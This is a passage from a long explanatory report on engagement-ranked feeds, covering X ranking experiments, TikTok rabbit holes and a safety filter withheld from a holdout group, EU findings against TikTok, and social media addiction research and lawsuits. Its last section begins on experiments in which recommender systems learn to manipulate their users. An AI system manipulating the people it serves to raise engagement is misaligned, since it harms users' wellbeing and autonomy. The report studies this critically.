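| Values in posts the user reposted | +0.41 | +0.28 |
| Values in posts the user replied to | −0.07 | +0.06 |

Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, at 0.30 overall, so the mismatch arose when the algorithm chose among those posts. Likes and reposts also matched people's values, but replies did not, presumably because people often reply to argue. Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which Democrats reply to posts they object to, and the ranker counts the replies as interest and shows them more such posts. This is plausible because X weights replies heavily.

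It remains a suggestion, because the study did not change anyone's feed or replies. The engagement figures come from 961 actions by 149 people, and only 6.8% of those actions (roughly 65) were replies. A repeat of the study again found a mismatch for Democrats (−0.20) but a slight match for Republicans (+0.04). A mismatch in values also may not mean that users are dissatisfied, since someone who ranks caring above everything else may still open X to follow football.

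If Epstein and colleagues are right, though, a platform could reduce the gap without surveys by giving less weight to replies and more to likes and reposts. The useful distinction would then be between considered and reactive signals, and surveys are one of several ways to collect the considered kind.

A good reason to trust surveys is that they can predict people's later, deliberate choices. Milli, Carroll and colleagues cite a workshop at which 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that using survey answers in ranking can improve retention (the share of users who keep coming back). In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the reflective self decides whether to come back. If users' survey answers were only what they thought sounded good, using those answers in ranking should not improve retention.

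A user's survey answer about whether they want more tweets like a given one is decent evidence of whether they were glad to see that tweet. It is much weaker evidence of whether they are better off, since a person may not want tweets about a war and yet later be glad to have known about it. It is no guide to how the feed affects everyone else, as the one-sided attacks in the stated-preference timeline show.

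### Moving hostile posts up and down

In the audit, people reported how they felt about the other side immediately after each tweet, so the results couldn't show whether the feeling outlasted the survey. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested this by altering people's feeds while they used them. *Science* published the experiment in 2025.

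Participants installed an extension that intercepted X's algorithmic "For You" feed before it appeared on screen. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility towards the other party, support for political violence or undemocratic practices, and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four features counted as hostile. The process added about three seconds when the feed first opened.

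In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed one of two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. Both experiments began with three days of ordinary use, followed by seven days of treatment. In one, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed. In the other, it added hostile posts from other participants' feeds that matched the user's own politics. Afterwards, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

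| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Change in warmth towards the other party | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.15 to 4.06 | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Piccardi and colleagues estimate that a two-degree change is about as much as partisan animosity among Americans has grown in three years. The effect of a week's reranking is still only two degrees on a hundred-degree scale, and both intervals come close to zero. The result is convincing because two separate experiments moved feelings in opposite directions, as predicted. Participants were probably not guessing what the researchers wanted, since 74% noticed no effect on their experience of X.

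Hostile posts made up about 11% of the average feed at the start. One experiment cut them to roughly 1%, and the other raised them to about 13%. The increase had as large an effect as the cut, even though it was a far smaller change. Inserted posts from outside someone's usual feed may affect people more, or the estimates may be too imprecise to compare.

In surveys placed inside the feed, anger also fell by about 5 points out of 100 when participants saw fewer hostile posts and rose by about 5 when they saw more. Sadness moved the same way. These emotional effects were no longer detectable in the end-of-study survey. The change in warmth was, but participants answered that survey the day after the treatment ended, so nobody knows whether the change lasted a month.

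Piccardi and colleagues found that changing the number of hostile posts people saw had no significant effect on engagement. Milli, Carroll and colleagues take this as a hopeful sign that platforms could demote hostile posts without losing business, but the evidence is weak. With fewer hostile posts, people liked 4.15% of posts instead of 4.96% and reposted 0.46% instead of 0.74%. With more of them, both rates rose. The study was too small to distinguish these differences from chance, but a real fall of a sixth in likes would worry a company that depends on engagement. However, hostile posts got no more engagement than other political posts. If that is generally true, a ranker that promotes political posts because people engage with them would also promote hostile ones, with no gain in engagement from the hostility.

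### Switching the algorithm on

Piccardi and colleagues changed the feed in a way that X never has. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the company's own ranker, using the setting that lets people choose between algorithmic and chronological feeds. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks.

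About three quarters of the participants were already using the algorithmic feed when the study began, so Gauthier and colleagues could separately measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off. The Facebook election experiment tested only the removal of ranking, so it would have missed any early effect that persisted afterwards.

Among the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, those who moved to the algorithm engaged more with X. Their opinions also moved to the right on current issues:

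| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Considered the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Held a negative view of Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% |
| Followed at least one conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% |

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on the 3,759 people who had started with it. Neither change affected party loyalty, hostility between the parties or life satisfaction.

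Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed more conservative posts, more posts from political activists and 58% fewer posts from news organisations. New users of the algorithm followed some of those activists, whose posts then also appear in the chronological feed. But no participant switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the claim that its effects persist is inferred by comparing two different groups. People who choose a chronological feed may also react differently to an algorithm from people who never left the default. The researchers adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but not for traits such as a desire for control, which they could not adjust for.

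The lack of any effect on hostility between the parties is compatible with Piccardi and colleagues' result. A chronological feed also contains plenty of hostile posts, so switching feeds changes their number much less than removing nine tenths of them does. Even together, the audit's finding about which posts X's ranker selects and the evidence that hostile posts make people feel colder toward the other party do not establish that the ranker made users more hostile to each other than a chronological feed would have.

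The shift in opinion is better established, but it is hard to attribute to the engagement objective. Posts in the algorithmic feed had almost five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed, so the ranker may have promoted conservative activists simply because they were popular. An earlier study cited by Gauthier and colleagues found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content before Musk bought the company. Musk's preferences could still have contributed in 2023, and an experiment that compares whole feeds can't separate their effect from that of the engagement objective.

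The ranker that X published in 2026 predicts whether a post will lead the user to follow its author, and scores the post higher when a follow is more likely. Each new follow changes the supply of posts from which the user's later feeds are drawn, so the ranker can affect what someone sees next year without planning months ahead.

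## TikTok: viewing time, rabbit holes and a withheld safeguard

X selects posts partly based on the accounts a user follows. TikTok's main feed, "For You", relies much less on who the user follows. It plays one short, full-screen video at a time, and the user swipes to get the next one.

This layout makes viewing time very informative. When several posts share a screen, the software has to infer which one the user is looking at. TikTok shows only one video at a time, so each video produces a viewing time even if the user never presses anything. Narayanan gives an engagement rate of about 5% for TikTok. At that rate, someone who sees 500 videos in a day leaves about 25 likes, comments and shares, but 500 viewing times.

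Viewing times are hard to interpret. Someone may stay on a video because it is funny or because it describes exactly how miserable they feel, and the time counts the same either way. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has accused TikTok of ignoring the difference. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes a press release in which the Commission says the algorithm treats repeated watching or liking as a positive sign of interest, even when the videos are about weight loss or body image.

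### How a feed narrows

Suppose a teenager having a bad week watches a video about loneliness to the end. The system records the long viewing time, raises its estimate of how long this user will watch similar videos, and recommends a few more. The teenager lingers on some of those too, which raises the estimate again. This happens without the teenager asking for sad videos or anyone at the company deciding to show them to this person.

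The rule below is much cruder than any real recommender, but it contains the same loop. After each batch of videos, the system changes the mix in the next one:

new odds = old odds × (average seconds on a distressing video / average seconds on any other video)

The odds are the number of distressing videos divided by the number of other videos. Suppose 5% of the first batch is distressing, and the user spends 20 seconds on each distressing video and 10 seconds on each of the others. The odds then double with every batch. The table gives the percentage of distressing videos in three versions of this invented feed.

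| Batch | No intervention | User presses "not interested" once, after batch 4 | Filter caps the share at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| 4 | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| 5 | 46% | 30% | 20% |
| 6 | 63% | 46% | 20% |
| 7 | 77% | 63% | 20% |

In this example, pressing the button halves the odds once, which cancels one doubling. The feed stops narrowing for one batch, then starts again because the user still lingers on the same videos.

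The user's tastes never change here. A rabbit hole can form just because the system learns what already holds someone's attention, so a narrowing feed isn't evidence that their preferences have shifted. The share of sad videos would rise faster if they also made people sadder and sadder people lingered longer, but that claim needs its own evidence.

The loop can also stop without intervention. If the teenager gets bored with the theme and spends only 10 seconds on each distressing video, the share of such videos in the feed stops rising. People presumably tire of most themes, so the average feed could look reasonably varied while a few users see little except one subject.

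Researchers can use fake accounts to test how TikTok's recommender responds to what a user watches. *Auditing TikTok’s Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* describes an experiment with 21 phones in three US states. The researchers created automated accounts, showed them either Democratic or Republican videos at the start, and recorded what TikTok recommended afterwards. This design lets researchers control what each account watches, which they can't do with real people. But the audit concerned politics, and a bot can't show whether a lonely teenager would have kept watching. Viewing records donated by real users could, although they would mix the recommender's influence with the user's own choices, as YouTube browsing records do.

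### TikTok's own assessment of the risk

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including risks from recommender systems. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's 2025 assessment, in which the company acknowledges that recommendations based on past engagement may narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing may harm their well-being even if every video complies with its rules. TikTok calls such material "Concentrated Content". It also acknowledges that recommender systems may contribute to extended use.

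TikTok's main remedy is a set of "dispersion models", which avoid recommending a run of similar videos on themes that may become a problem when repeated. They resemble the cap in the table, but TikTok doesn't disclose where the cap is, saying only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information".

TikTok rates the risk as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. Isola makes two good objections. First, the ratings cover a category that also includes extended use, comparing oneself with others and dangerous challenges, so they don't measure the risk from repetition separately. Second, TikTok supports the lower rating with figures on how many videos it removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion applies to videos that TikTok doesn't remove, so these figures don't show whether someone still gets a fifth video in a row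 on the same theme.

Isola also found little in the assessment about what users see after their first video on a theme, such as how often similar videos follow, whether those videos become more extreme, and whether a run of them keeps people on the app longer. TikTok could measure all of these, and for at least one earlier version of its filter, it had an experiment that should have measured how often similar videos follow.

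### The users who did not get the filter

In December 2021 TikTok announced that it was testing ways to avoid recommending clusters of similar videos that could be harmful when people watched them repeatedly. According to a letter to the company from Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal (US Senate, 2026), TikTok did not announce that it was withholding the change from about 10% of its American users, roughly 15 million people.

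The experiment became public in August 2026, when Bloomberg Businessweek reported on a confidential TikTok review that the company had handed over in litigation and a court had sealed. Olivia Carville, who obtained the document, summarised it in a later article, *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment* (Carville, 2026). TikTok had switched off the filter for a randomly chosen holdout group.

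One member of that group was Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York State. TikTok's software selected his account at random on 25 January 2022, and he died by suicide in February. The Next Web reports in *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users “by design”* that TikTok wrote its 14-page review in March 2023, after Bloomberg Businessweek asked about the safety of teenagers.

TikTok's reviewers examined the 7,563 videos that Nasca saw in the last two weeks of his life, an average of 540 a day. They found that 73%, about 5,500 videos, had themes such as sadness or mental health struggles but did not break the company's rules. Almost 10%, about 750, did break them. The rules broken were those against normalising suicide or self-harm, according to *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026).

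The experiment's filter against repetition is meant for the first and much larger group of videos. TikTok's moderators should have kept the second group away from every user, with or without the filter.

Tubefilter's *Senators question TikTok over algorithm experiment that denied users protection* quotes the reviewers as writing that Nasca's account "fell into a filter bubble", which here means much the same as a rabbit hole. But they also wrote that the protections against such bubbles had not applied to him "by design". According to Carville, they described the decision about how many users to affect as "a delicate balance across safety and the ability to measure impact on DAU". DAU, or daily active users, is the number of people who open the app on a given day.

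This is unusually direct evidence of how engagement can affect a decision about safety. If Stepanov's account is accurate, Facebook required a fix for harmful reshares to avoid a material loss of meaningful social interactions. TikTok had already given its fix to most users but withheld it from millions of others, partly to measure its effect on daily use.

### Was the experiment unreasonable?

TikTok told Bloomberg that the test was routine and that it had since refined its testing. Holdout groups are common, and Netflix used one to measure the value of its improved recommendations. Without one, a company could confuse the effect of a safety filter with that of a new season or video trend.

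The size and length of the experiment are harder to defend. It ran for up to a year. TikTok's own reviewers recommended cutting the holdout group to less than 1% of users and the duration to seven days, and noted that even 1% would leave at least 1.8 million Americans without the update. Fifteen million people going without the filter for a full year adds up to about 5.5 billion user-days, more than 400 times the roughly 13 million for 1.8 million people over a week.

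A former leader of a TikTok trust and safety team, who worked there during the test but didn't know about it, told Bloomberg that the test group was too large. He also thought the test should have excluded minors and content such as videos about suicide. According to The Next Web, TikTok did not directly address those points.

*A TikTok A/B Test Proves It Is Responsible for What Users See*, a commentary on Bloomberg's report, contrasts TikTok's rollout of the filter with Google's practice of trying new features on a small group before expanding them. TikTok gave the filter to 90% of users, which suggests that it already expected an improvement. The commentary also raises the question of whether TikTok would have withdrawn the filter if it had reduced daily use. The quoted parts of the review don't settle this, because they show that TikTok was measuring the loss of engagement, which is compatible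 with having decided to accept it.

Blackburn and Blumenthal called the experiment "depraved" and put 13 questions to TikTok, with a deadline of 1 September 2026. They asked for the complete review, the reason for including minors, and every metric the company had used. Bloomberg Businessweek published the internal document a few days after the deadline, according to Cretalive's *Bloomberg* (2026).

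TikTok also faces a New York lawsuit alleging that it later ran "ghost" and "placebo" tests on thousands of children and teenagers, according to The News International's *TikTok allegedly used 'Placebo' safety tools on teens in engagement experiments* (2026). According to the suit, when these users tried to turn on a safety feature, TikTok gave some of them versions that did nothing so that it could measure engagement and advertising revenue. Tech Times UK's *TikTok Gave Kids Fake 'Placebo' Safety Buttons in Twisted Tests* (2026) reports that TikTok disputes the allegations.

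A placebo button has a scientific purpose because it can separate the effect of a feature from the effect of believing it is on. But if the allegations are true, the placebo button would be worse than the 2022 holdout experiment in one respect. Users in the holdout group had not asked for the filter, while users given the placebo would have asked for protection and wrongly believed they had it.

### What one account can show

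The review is good evidence of what Nasca watched but much weaker evidence of why he died, and nobody can establish from one account what would have happened if the filter had been on.

The figures cover only the last two weeks, and Nasca had been in the holdout group for less than a month. Someone already in distress may linger on videos about distress, so the feed may reflect the person's state as well as worsen it. Senator Blackburn described Nasca as a happy boy without mental health problems and said the videos changed him within weeks. If that is right, the feed is a more plausible cause, but her description is not a clinical assessment.

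It is also unclear how much the filter would have changed. According to the commentary on Bloomberg's report, people with the filter probably saw depressing videos too. The Commission has since concluded that TikTok's efforts to diversify the feed don't reduce repetition enough. If the 2021 filter was equally weak, switching it on might have made little difference to Nasca's feed. The experiment would then be less important as a cause, but this would hardly help TikTok, because the other 90% of users would also have had little protection.

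TikTok can answer part of the question. Because it assigned accounts at random, any systematic difference between the 10% and the 90% comes from the filter. With groups of about 15 million and 135 million people, the company could detect even small differences in how many distressing videos people watched, how often they pressed "not interested" or how many searched for help. Deaths are rarer and TikTok may not learn of them, so the experiment may not show whether the filter saved lives. The senators asked for the differences between the two groups, which would be far more informative about the filter than any number of individual histories.

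In a statement to Bloomberg, a TikTok spokesperson expressed sympathy for any family that had suffered a loss and said the company was "deeply committed to the safety and well-being of users". In written answers to Congress in May 2023, TikTok said it did not believe that using the platform had caused anyone's suicide. It had reviewed Nasca's account two months earlier, but its answer did not mention the experiment.

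Nasca's parents sued TikTok for wrongful death in 2023. A judge dismissed the case in 2025 under Section 230, the American law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post, and an appeal is pending. TikTok settled a different case just before a California trial in which the jury found against YouTube and Instagram.

### The Commission's case against addictive design

European regulators can act against a platform without having to explain any individual's death. Under the DSA, it is enough that the platform failed to assess a risk properly or to take effective measures against it. The Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok on 19 February 2024, according to IT-Online, and issued three sets of preliminary findings in 2026. These are accusations that TikTok can answer before the Commission decides. The July set concerns the safety of minors' accounts (IDPC, *European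 Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act*, 2026), and the other two concern attention capture.

On 6 February the European Commission objected to four TikTok features: infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) argues that a constant supply of new videos encourages people to keep scrolling and puts them on "autopilot". This state resembles the impulsive self in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

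The Commission examined TikTok's risk assessments, internal data and documents, and its answers to requests for information. It also reviewed scientific research and interviewed experts, including specialists in behavioural addiction. It concluded that TikTok had disregarded indicators of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It found the screen-time tools too easy to dismiss and thought the parental controls required time and skill that parents may not have.

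The claim about neglected indicators is easier to prove than the claim about addiction. For the first, the Commission has to show that TikTok had relevant information and left it out of the assessment. The second depends on whether infinite scroll reduces people's self-control, which is a scientific question, and the Commission claims only that research shows it "may".

The Commission wants TikTok to phase out infinite scroll and similar features, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender. A TikTok spokesperson called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). Most of these features are part of the interface, so TikTok could change them without changing its ranking objective.

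### The Commission's case against the recommender

In its preliminary findings of 6 November, the European Commission challenged the objective itself. It objected that the more users interact with one type of content, the more of it the algorithm recommends, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). Officials said that, to their knowledge, this was the first enforcement action of its kind in the world (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*).

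The investigators deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" videos and those in the "SkinnyTok" trend. One official called this the "least harmful" category of content. A single video about someone's lunch is innocuous, but officials argue that hundreds of them can harm a young person who is anxious about weight. Moderators who judge videos one at a time can't catch this cumulative effect.

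The Commission obtained TikTok's internal documents and data, and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. At Nasca's rate of viewing, 20,000 videos would last one person about 37 days, so we can learn little from the number alone about how common rabbit holes are. How the investigators chose the videos and whose feeds they represent matters much more. Officials keep the detailed testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, which is sensible but prevents outsiders from checking the result.

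The investigators concluded that none of TikTok's ways out of the loop works well enough:

| Measure | The Commission's preliminary view |
|---|---|
| Dispersion models | Do not sufficiently reduce how often similar videos appear |
| Refreshing the feed | Helps only briefly |
| "Not interested" button | Stops working after a while |

According to the press release, the last failure happens because the algorithm gives viewing time priority over the user's choice to see less of something. The same thing happens in the invented feed above, where the next batch of viewing times outweighs one press of the button. The system has both a stated preference and an implicit signal that conflicts with it, and it follows the implicit signal.

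The findings don't establish how much harm the repetition does. The experts can judge that a sequence looks dangerous, but measuring its effect would require comparing people who saw such videos close together with similar people who saw them spread out. TikTok's holdout experiment came close to that comparison, assuming the filter did spread the videos out.

TikTok said the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate and distort our platform’s architecture" (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). It added that it gives users direct and intuitive control over what they see, but did not specify in that statement what the Commission had got wrong about the architecture. TikTok can now inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing.

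If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, does not publish its global revenue, but Stokel-Walker cites a report that it hoped for as much as $186 billion in 2025, which would make the maximum fine about $11 billion. A decision may take some time, since Isola told Stokel-Walker in February that the process had taken a year or more in an earlier case.

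The Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time to choose recommendations, rely more on explicit preferences, make the controls easier to find and test the algorithm regularly. Officials said the investigation had inspired part of the proposed EU KIDS Act, which would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children.

If TikTok stopped using viewing time, it would lose most of its data. On the 500-video day described earlier, the system would have about 25 responses to learn from instead of 500 viewing times, and its recommendations might well become less accurate for people who have no problem with the feed.

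Replacing viewing time with likes would not necessarily break the loop either. If the teenager likes distressing videos twice as often as other videos, a system that uses likes instead of seconds in the rule above will produce exactly the same table. The Commission's description of the problem includes liking as well as watching. The change would help people who watch such videos without wanting more of them, but a lonely teenager may sincerely like a video about loneliness.

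## Instagram: the evidence on compulsive use and the trials

The European Commission's case against TikTok's design depends partly on whether people use such apps more than they want to. In the United States, lawyers have put that question to juries, most often about Instagram, which Meta owns. Economists had begun gathering data on the question some years earlier.

The easiest way to study compulsive use is to ask people about it. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports that many people say they spend more time on social media than they would prefer, and that social media and smartphones rank among the top activities for which people perceive self-control problems. But people can complain about their phones without giving anything up, and they may be saying what they think they ought to say. It is more informative to offer them a way to cut down and see whether they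 take it.

### Limits that people set for themselves

In a field experiment, Allcott and colleagues paid people to cut down on social media for a limited time. Part of the reduction lasted after the payments stopped. The researchers take this as evidence of habit formation, in which using an app now makes people want it more later.

They also gave people a tool for limiting their own future screen time. Nobody had to set a limit, and people who always stop when they mean to would gain nothing from one. The tool still reduced use substantially. In the two-selves model, this is the reflective self restraining the impulsive one. Participants also said they were less likely to lose sleep or to use their phones to procrastinate, according to SIEPR's *Hooked on your smartphone?*

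Allcott and colleagues then fitted a model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. The limits alone may understate the problem, because people can set them too loosely and the participants were only partly aware of their self-control problems. Habit also magnifies lapses. If temptation adds 30 minutes to someone's daily use, and a third of any extra use in one period carries over into the next, the extra use eventually settles at 30 / (1 − 1/3), or 45 minutes a day.

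The finding that people cut down when they could set limits is more solid than the 31% estimate, which depends on the model. Even if that estimate is exactly right, self-control problems do not explain the other 69% of use.

### Four weeks without Facebook

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020) reports an earlier experiment on what people lose and gain by leaving Facebook altogether. Shortly before the 2018 midterm elections, Allcott, Braghieri and two co-authors asked 2,844 American users how much money they would want to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The researchers then paid a random subset to deactivate and checked that they did.

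People who deactivated Facebook for four weeks spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news, became less politically polarised and reported higher well-being. Afterwards, they used Facebook much less than they had before deactivating.

If people overvalue Facebook out of habit, they should ask for less money to give it up once they have tried living without it. *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media?*, in Chicago Policy Review, reports that the amount people asked for fell by only 14%, and concludes that standard methods overestimate what social media is worth to them. Allcott and Braghieri emphasise the 86% that remained, and conclude that any such bias is probably minor compared with the large benefit users get.

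Both can be right, and neither contradicts the 31%. Someone who would want $100 to give up Facebook for a month may get nearly all of that value from the first twenty minutes they spend on it each day, when they read messages and see photos of their sister's baby. They could waste the next half-hour every day and still sincerely want close to $100.

The gain in well-being is an average, which could hide a large benefit for a few people. Participants also gave up the whole app, so the gain is not evidence about the effect of the ranking alone.

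### Paying for everyone to leave

The deactivation experiment tested what happens when one person leaves and most of their friends stay. Someone who quits Instagram alone may miss invitations and jokes that they wouldn't miss if nobody used it. To separate the two situations, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American college students how much money they would need to leave TikTok or Instagram while everyone else stayed. They also asked how much the students would pay, or want to receive, for everyone to leave, including themselves. The answers could affect what happened, so students had a reason to be honest.

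The figures in the first two rows below come from a brief on an early version of *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, and the last row follows from them.

| Average student | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $59 | $47 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $28 | $10 |
| Implied loss from being off the platform while others stay | $87 | $57 |

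The last row for TikTok values the student's situation at zero when nobody is on the platform. The student would pay $28 to reach that situation, so using TikTok along with everyone else is worth −$28. The student would need another $59 in compensation to be the only one to leave, so that is worth −$87.

Economists usually consider only the $59 and conclude that TikTok benefits its users. By the second measure, TikTok harms the average student, who would prefer that it did not exist but keeps using it to avoid being left out. In the early version, 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users were worse off because the platforms existed. *I'll pay money to get rid of social media* gives the 2024 version's figures as 60% and 46%.

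Handel, Jiménez-Durán and Roth (2026) report a sample of more than 1,000 students and identify fear of missing out as a key reason for use. College students live unusually close to the people they follow, so the trap may be weaker for someone like a retired person who uses Instagram to look at gardens. The students were also predicting how they would feel on a campus without the apps, which few of them had experienced.

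The result weakens a reassuring part of Kleinberg and colleagues' model, in which users leave once the app makes them worse off than doing something else. If leaving while others stay is worth −$87 to a user, a platform can make its users quite miserable before they go. Return visits are then weaker evidence that people are glad the service exists. But this trap could also form without an engagement-maximising feed, around a chronological app or group messaging, as long as everyone's friends were there.

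### Whether "addiction" is the right word

Allcott and colleagues define "addiction" as a combination of habit formation and self-control problems, and social media meets that definition. A doctor might reasonably require more for a diagnosis, such as serious disruption to the person's life.

The choice of word may also matter to a jury. It matters less for attention capture, because a healthy person can waste half an hour a day against their own judgement, and the limits users set for themselves are good evidence that some do.

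### The dispute over teenagers

Thousands of young users and their relatives have sued the companies, accusing them of profiting at the expense of young people's mental health, according to Claims Journal's *Snap Finalizing Settlement to Avoid LA Trial on Addiction Claims* (2026). The companies deny this and point to users' good experiences online and their own tools for parents.

Sadness may lead teenagers to spend more time on Instagram, so a finding that heavy users are unhappier would not establish that the app made them so. A study that compares heavy and light users in the same school would also miss any harm that social media does to the whole group, including teenagers who stay off it. The student experiment makes such harm plausible.

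Meta's own research might help to resolve the dispute. Four states alleged that Meta designed its apps to keep minors hooked despite what its researchers had told it (Bansal, 2026, *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*). Meta settled with the states before the judge ruled on that allegation.

### The Los Angeles verdict

The first of these cases to reach a jury concerned a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, or K.G.M., who blamed a childhood addiction to social media for aggravating her psychological problems. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. In March 2026, after five weeks of evidence, the jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The jury awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive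 damages.

Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused both companies a new trial in early June, and both filed appeals in July. YouTube had argued throughout that it is not a social media platform.

Claims Journal reports that the jury found the companies negligent in the design and operation of their platforms and held that they should have warned young users. That finding covers much more than ranking. Kaley's lawyers concentrated on features such as autoplay, and jurors could have reached the same verdict by blaming autoplay alone, without blaming the recommender.

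The term "substantial factor" also allows for other causes, and a civil jury decides only what is more likely than not. The verdict therefore supports the claim that these products harmed one person. Testing whether the engagement objective caused that harm would require comparing similar users of the same app under different objectives, which no trial has done. *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026) reports law professor Gregory Dickinson's view that plaintiffs struggle to show that a specific feature caused harm.

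### Whether design claims are claims about speech

Meta's main legal objection is that the distinction between design and content is false. According to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*, Meta argued that Kaley was addicted to other people's posts, not to the platforms, and that Section 230 should therefore protect the company.

The objection is partly right, because infinite scroll does harm only when combined with posts that people want to see. But a feature can add to the harm even when the posts stay the same. If a teenager would watch four videos with autoplay off and forty with it on, autoplay causes the additional harm, even though every video is somebody's speech.

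Ranking is harder to separate from content, because changing the ranker changes which posts people see. Meta's objection is therefore stronger against a claim about the engagement objective than against one about autoplay.

The courts have not settled whether Section 230 protects Meta from liability. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, said that Section 230 can provide a defence to liability but not immunity from being sued, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*. The court dismissed Meta's appeal as premature, so Meta can still raise that defence.

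Companies have also won some rulings. A California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts, as Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports.

### New Mexico and the settlement with the states

In August 2026 a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay for a $567 million fund to reduce harms to young people. Later that month Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, by the Alabama Attorney General's count (2026). The settlement ended the trial in Oakland, California, which had begun less than ten days earlier. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. According to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), it agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion, $12 billion of it guaranteed. Most of the rest depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept equivalent obligations.

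The limits on use also depend on those rivals. California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) gives these defaults for users under 18, which only a parent can lift:

| | Meta alone | If rivals accept similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |

Meta must also mute notifications at night and during school hours, hide like counts, ban cosmetic-surgery filters and offer teenagers a feed without personalisation. Only the unpersonalised feed changes the ranking, and only for teenagers who choose it. The settlement does not address infinite scroll, as the Stanford researcher Jennifer King pointed out to Bansal and Hendrix.

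Linking the limits to rivals makes sense if teenagers would otherwise move to another app, as adults in the Facebook election experiment partly did. A shared night block may also help in a way that individual limits cannot, because a teenager who logs off at ten misses less if everyone else has to log off too.

The settlement could produce evidence about impulsive use because it requires "productive pause" prompts. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that if many people left at such a prompt, it would be a sign of impulsive use. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's data, but Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute expects the audit reports to stay confidential. If they do, the public will not learn whether many people leave at the prompts.

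### Trials that end before a verdict

The next Los Angeles trial was to hear the claims of two teenagers, an 18-year-old from Mississippi and a 16-year-old from Illinois, who said that heavy social media use had contributed to their depression, anxiety and eating disorders. TikTok and YouTube settled before the trial. Jury selection against Meta and Snap began on 28 October, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media’s harms* (2026). Meta settled two days later and Snap on 2 November, on confidential terms, so no jury heard the case. A trial planned for July had also not taken place, because three companies settled and the plaintiff dropped the claim against Meta.

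California's state courts and the federal courts have each gathered more than 3,000 such cases and chosen a few as "bellwethers", whose results should help both sides estimate what the rest are worth. Eric Goldman, a law professor, told Bansal that settlements defeat this purpose because parties who settle drop out of the sample. Dickinson thinks companies are settling even cases they might win, to avoid an enormous verdict. A settlement is therefore poor evidence that a company believed its product caused the harm.

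In May, the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group critical of the companies, reported that the next federal trial involving a school district, Tucson Unified in Arizona, was due in January 2027.

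## Experiments in which systems learn to manipulate their users

The Instagram trials did not compare similar users under different objectives. Researchers can make that comparison by simulating both the users and the app. Several groups have done so, mostly to test an argument from Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), a book about keeping AI under human control.

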